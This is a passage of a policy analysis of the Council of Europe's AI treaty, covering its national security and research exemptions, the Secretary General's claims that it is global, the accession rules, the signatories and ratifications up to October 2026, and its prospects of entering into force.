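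The restriction continued after the negotiations. In 2025, the Commission proposed a decision on joining the treaty under which its representatives should not even discuss AI activities related to national security at meetings of the parties.

Hoxtell reports two American arguments for covering national security. The first was that a treaty with national security obligations would keep out governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, unless they accepted those obligations. The second was that democracies hoping to set a global standard should not excuse themselves on security grounds. A government participant and a civil society representative both described the second argument to Hoxtell, but only the civil society representative described the first.

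It is also the weaker of the two, because it assumes that a government that did not intend to comply would refuse to sign. And the treaty has another barrier to entry, since countries that did not take part in the negotiations can join only if the Committee of Ministers invites them.

Press reports support Hoxtell's account of the EU's position but do not confirm the account of the American position. In June 2023 Euractiv wrote that countries were discussing an exemption for national security, without saying which countries wanted it. According to Digital Watch's January 2024 summary, the Commission favoured excluding systems developed exclusively for national security and defence, in line with EU law.

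The sources conflict on how wide the exemptions were. Digital Watch's report on the deadlock describes exemptions for national security, defence and law enforcement that were much broader than those in the AI Act. The Commission describes the treaty's exemptions as aligned with the Act's and does not list law enforcement among them. The Explanatory Report lets governments take the particular features of policing and border control into account, which is much less than an exemption.

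Digital Watch has a point about national security. The AI Act exempts systems used *exclusively* for national security, while the treaty exempts activities "related to" protecting it. If an agency used one system for both ordinary policing and counter-intelligence, the AI Act's exemption would not apply to the system, but the treaty's could still apply to the counter-intelligence work.

All the national security clauses in the published draft allowed some exemption, so by December 2023 the United States had probably given up on full coverage or was seeking it only in private. Option B was the most permissive and let each government decide which measures its security required. Option C let a party restrict the treaty's provisions only where AI activities were necessary to protect essential security interests. Options A and A2 exempted activities protecting those interests if the activities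 were consistent with international law, including human rights law.

The final clause is closest to option A. Parties need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security, "with the understanding that" those activities are consistent with international law and respect democratic institutions and processes. The December wording was stronger because it used "if", which made lawful conduct a condition of the exemption. A security agency that broke human rights law could have lost its exemption. "With the understanding that" is easier to read as a statement of what governments expect of one another. The final clause also dropped the word "essential", which had limited the interests a government could invoke. Hoxtell counts the final clause's reference to international law as a victory for civil society, and it was one compared with no reference at all.

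The reference to international law adds no new protection either, since the human rights treaties a country has joined already bind its security services. The exemption removes what the AI treaty itself would add, such as the duties to assess risks and to give people the information they need to challenge a decision.

AlgorithmWatch had warned that governments would use a national security exemption as cover for uses of AI that violate rights, and ECNL asked negotiators in a March 2024 letter to reject blanket exemptions. The EU replied with an essentially legal argument that its member states had kept their sovereignty over security. That explains why the Commission could not agree to a treaty that covered national security, but it does not answer the campaigners' concern about what security services might do.

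National defence was less contentious. The January 2023 draft already excluded it, and the Commission attributes the final exclusion to the Council of Europe's founding statute, which leaves defence outside the organisation's work. In 2022, Japan had asked how anyone could separate military from civilian AI at the design stage, when the same system might serve both purposes, and how "national defence" differed from the broader term "national security". The final treaty exempts both, so the boundary between them now matters less, but Japan's question about systems with several uses remains.

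### Research and development

Civil society groups wanted the treaty to cover AI from the earliest research, so that developers could not build harmful systems without scrutiny. Government officials feared that this would stifle innovation, and argued that the risks to human rights arise when people use a system. The final treaty excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would probably cover a trial of an unreleased facial recognition system on people in a public square, but would not usually cover a laboratory experiment.

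## The claim that the treaty would be global

Governments justified the loose rules on companies as necessary for wide membership. Pejčinović Burić promoted the same aim in public, calling the treaty global, potentially global or open to the world on seven documented occasions between September 2023 and September 2024.

### Her statements over a year

At a United Nations side event in September 2023, Pejčinović Burić conceded that Europe was drafting the treaty, but said it could "foster cooperation and policymaking on a global scale". She hoped the countries represented there would join the effort, and welcomed others "where they share our aims and values". On 1 November she made the same case at an international summit on AI safety in England. The Council of Europe's *Secretary General at Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit in Bletchley Park* (2023) says she presented the draft as "a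 potentially global treaty".

In Kranj on 5 February 2024, Pejčinović Burić described the convention as "Made in Europe, but open to the world" and said she hoped that many countries on other continents would ratify it.

Her language became firmer once the committee had finished the text. In the Council of Europe statement of 15 March, she said the treaty "will be a global instrument" and that countries from all over the world would be eligible to join after the ministers adopted it. When the ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May, the Council of Europe quoted her calling it a "first-of-its-kind, global treaty" that answered a need felt by states "in different continents which share the same values".

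By June she was more cautious again. She spoke in Vilnius at EuroDIG, an annual conference on internet governance. According to a machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Main Topic 3* (2024), she compared the treaty to two older ones that countries outside Europe can join, the Cybercrime Convention and Convention 108 on data protection, and said it had potential among countries around the world "that share our values". At the signing ceremony on 5 September, according to the Council of Europe, she spoke of "a potentially global reach" and said she hoped ratifications would follow quickly.

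Pejčinović Burić was claiming that countries everywhere could join the treaty, that states on several continents had helped to write it, and that many countries would ratify it.

### Who may join

The 46 member states, the EU and the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiation can sign the treaty directly, which makes 58 possible signatories. Every other country needs an invitation from the Committee of Ministers, which can issue one only after the treaty has entered into force.

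A note by the Council of Europe's Treaty Office explains the procedure. A country's foreign minister normally writes to the Secretary General to ask for an invitation. The secretariat consults all the member states, along with any parties from outside the organisation. A working group of the Committee of Ministers examines the request before the ministers decide. All the existing parties must agree, so any one of them can block an applicant. An invitation lapses after five years.

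Her statement of March 2024 was therefore wrong about timing. A country such as Brazil or Nigeria, which had not taken part in the talks, could not join when the treaty was adopted. It had to wait for the treaty to enter into force, which had still not happened in October 2026. Hoxtell also overstates the treaty's openness when he calls it "universally open to accession", because an applicant needs both an invitation and the consent of every party.

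No region is excluded, however, and the procedure fits the condition that Pejčinović Burić attached to membership. The treaty's preamble calls for a "globally applicable legal framework" but refers to extending cooperation to states that "share the same values". It sets no test of those values, so the existing parties must judge each applicant. Under Article 23, a party that is not a Council of Europe member can also face measures if the Committee of Ministers breaks off relations with it over conduct comparable to a member state's serious violation of human rights or the rule of law.

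The treaty is open to like-minded countries on any continent. That condition is reasonable for a human rights treaty, but it makes "open to the world" misleading. Pejčinović Burić stated the condition in September 2023 and June 2024, but it was missing from the Kranj speech.

The two older treaties she cited show that this kind of openness can produce a wide membership. By October 2023 the Cybercrime Convention had 68 parties, with at least one on every continent except Antarctica. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that eight non-European countries have signed Convention 108. But the Cybercrime Convention dates from 2001, and Convention 108 dates from 1981 and took four years to enter into force. They are better evidence that the AI treaty might have a wide membership by the 2040s than that it was global in 2024.

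### Who helped to write it

Global Partners Digital's *The Council of Europe's AI Treaty* (2023), written with civil society groups from Colombia, Georgia, Brazil and Nigeria, criticised the geographical balance of the talks while they were still under way. It appeared on 19 October 2023, between the UN speech and the Bletchley summit. It found the committee "almost entirely European and North American", with Israel and Japan the only other countries actively involved. South America, Africa and Southeast Asia had no observer states, and nearly all the observer organisations had their offices in Europe or North America.

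Global Partners Digital accepted that a regional organisation would have a regional membership, but objected that the committee wanted a global treaty, which could affect countries that had no say in it. Some might join later, and others might copy its rules into their own laws. The text would then suit the countries that had written it, which are also home to many of the companies selling AI to the rest of the world.

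The criticism was accurate when it appeared, but the membership changed soon afterwards. Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay and Australia gained seats, though too late to have much influence on the text. When Pejčinović Burić spoke in May 2024 of support from states in different continents, the participants included states from the Americas, Asia and Oceania, but none from Africa or from South or Southeast Asia.

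China, India and Russia were also absent, which Hoxtell says left the treaty with a "legitimacy gap". One of his interviewees said the Biden administration saw the treaty as a possible tool in its contest with rivals such as China. Washington probably saw the treaty as a way to unite democracies and did not consider China's absence a flaw. But China is one of the largest developers of AI, and it could now join only if every party agreed.

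In October 2023, Global Partners Digital objected that the draft let governments measure AI against their human rights obligations under international law *or* their domestic law, which could help a government with weak laws of its own. Article 4 of the final text refers to international law *and* domestic law. This is an improvement, but it does not put international law first, which the critics had asked for.

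They had less success in winning protection for the workers, often in poorer countries, who do jobs such as content moderation for AI companies. The treaty mentions employment and labour only in its preamble, as something governments should be encouraged to consider.

They also worried about the cost of the independent oversight the treaty requires. Global Partners Digital warned that countries with few resources might never receive an invitation to join the treaty, or might join without being able to implement it. It suggested a support programme like the Octopus Project, which uses voluntary contributions to help countries join and apply the Cybercrime Convention. The AI treaty only encourages its parties to help others join. It also requires parties from outside the Council of Europe to help pay for the Conference of the Parties, which will oversee the treaty.

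### Who has signed

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's official table for the Council of Europe treaty listed 21 signatories and one ratification.

| Date of signature | Council of Europe members and the EU | Countries outside Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, EU | Israel, United States |
| November 2024 to May 2025 | Montenegro, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine | Canada, Japan |
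| September 2025 to June 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia, Albania | Uruguay |

The treaty has come close to covering Europe, at least in signatures. Fifteen of the Council of Europe's 46 member states have signed it. The EU's 27 members have not signed separately, because the EU has exclusive competence over the treaty's subject and signed for the whole Union. Only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye are missing.

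Five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the treaty have signed it, while Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. Okolo and Raji noted that as of July 2025 it had no signatory from the "Global Majority", their term for economically marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Uruguay became the first that September and is still the only one of the five Latin American negotiators to have signed.

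A Council of Europe leaflet from 2026 counts "all G7 members" among the signatories, which is true only if the EU's signature is taken to cover France, Germany and Italy. It also announces "A global framework in place", although the treaty was not yet in force.

### What the EU's ratification adds

Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. Three months must then pass, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month. If the last ratification needed came on 10 January, for example, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

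The European Parliament consented to the EU joining the Council of Europe treaty in March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified it on 15 May, during a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). This was the first ratification, twenty months after the signing ceremony. Nobody had ratified the treaty by the end of 2025, so it could not have entered into force that year, as some websites had reported it did.

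The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts only towards the five, because the EU is a signatory but not a member state. The treaty still needs four more, and in practice at least three of them must come from member states outside the EU, such as Norway, the United Kingdom or Ukraine, because EU countries cannot ratify separately unless the EU empowers them to.

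EU states could join the treaty individually, but probably not in time to help bring it into force. Under the Commission's text on joining, which EU Monitor reproduces, the EU would seek 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties. If it cannot get them, the Commission should propose letting EU states join alongside it. But the Conference will adopt its voting rules only after the treaty has entered into force. The demand for 27 votes may also matter to countries outside Europe. If the treaty began with five parties and the EU had 27 votes, the other four would have little influence on any decision taken by majority.

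The EU's ratification will legally bring 27 countries under the treaty once it is in force. The practical effect in those countries will be smaller, because the EU confirmed when it ratified that it will rely on the AI Act for private companies. The ratification does not bring in any countries outside Europe.

Hoxtell thought in November 2025 that the treaty would probably get enough ratifications to enter into force. That may take some time. In Switzerland, Schneider's country, the government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but OFCOM, the federal communications office, does not expect to consult on the necessary legislation until spring 2027. If no other state had ratified by the end of October 2026, the treaty could not take effect before 1 March 2027.

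The treaty could enter into force with only the EU and four European states as parties, so entry into force would not settle whether it is global, either. Once it is in force, however, the Committee of Ministers could start inviting countries that took no part in the negotiation. The treaty's wider reach therefore depends first on a few European parliaments and governments.

### The United States and the prospects beyond Europe

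The most important signature from outside Europe came from the United States. The Biden administration signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, but left office four months later without ratifying it.

Hoxtell considers it "highly unlikely" that the United States will ratify under President Trump. He relies on a single interview, but other evidence supports his view. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had a similar focus to the treaty. The Dutch table shows no American ratification in the two years after the signing. It also shows no renunciation of the signature, so a later administration could still ratify the treaty.

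Hoxtell argues that the American absence makes the treaty less likely to gain support internationally, at a time when governments talk more about competitiveness and national security than about binding rules. But he also reports the view that a few important ratifications could draw in more countries, because the first parties will write the Conference's rules and others will want a seat. Ratification by Canada, Japan, Israel or Uruguay could have this effect, but none of them had ratified by 23 October 2026.

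The Council of Europe has looked for support in Latin America and Africa. Its human rights director, Hanne Juncher, discussed the treaty with the African Union in Cairo in November 2024. Canada and Japan signed in Paris the following February, just before an event on Africa's role in AI governance, according to Alain Berset's *Canada and Japan sign Council of Europe’s first ever global treaty*. Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and South Korea have expressed interest in becoming observers to the committee. None of the six took part in drafting the treaty, so even as observers they would need an invitation to join it.
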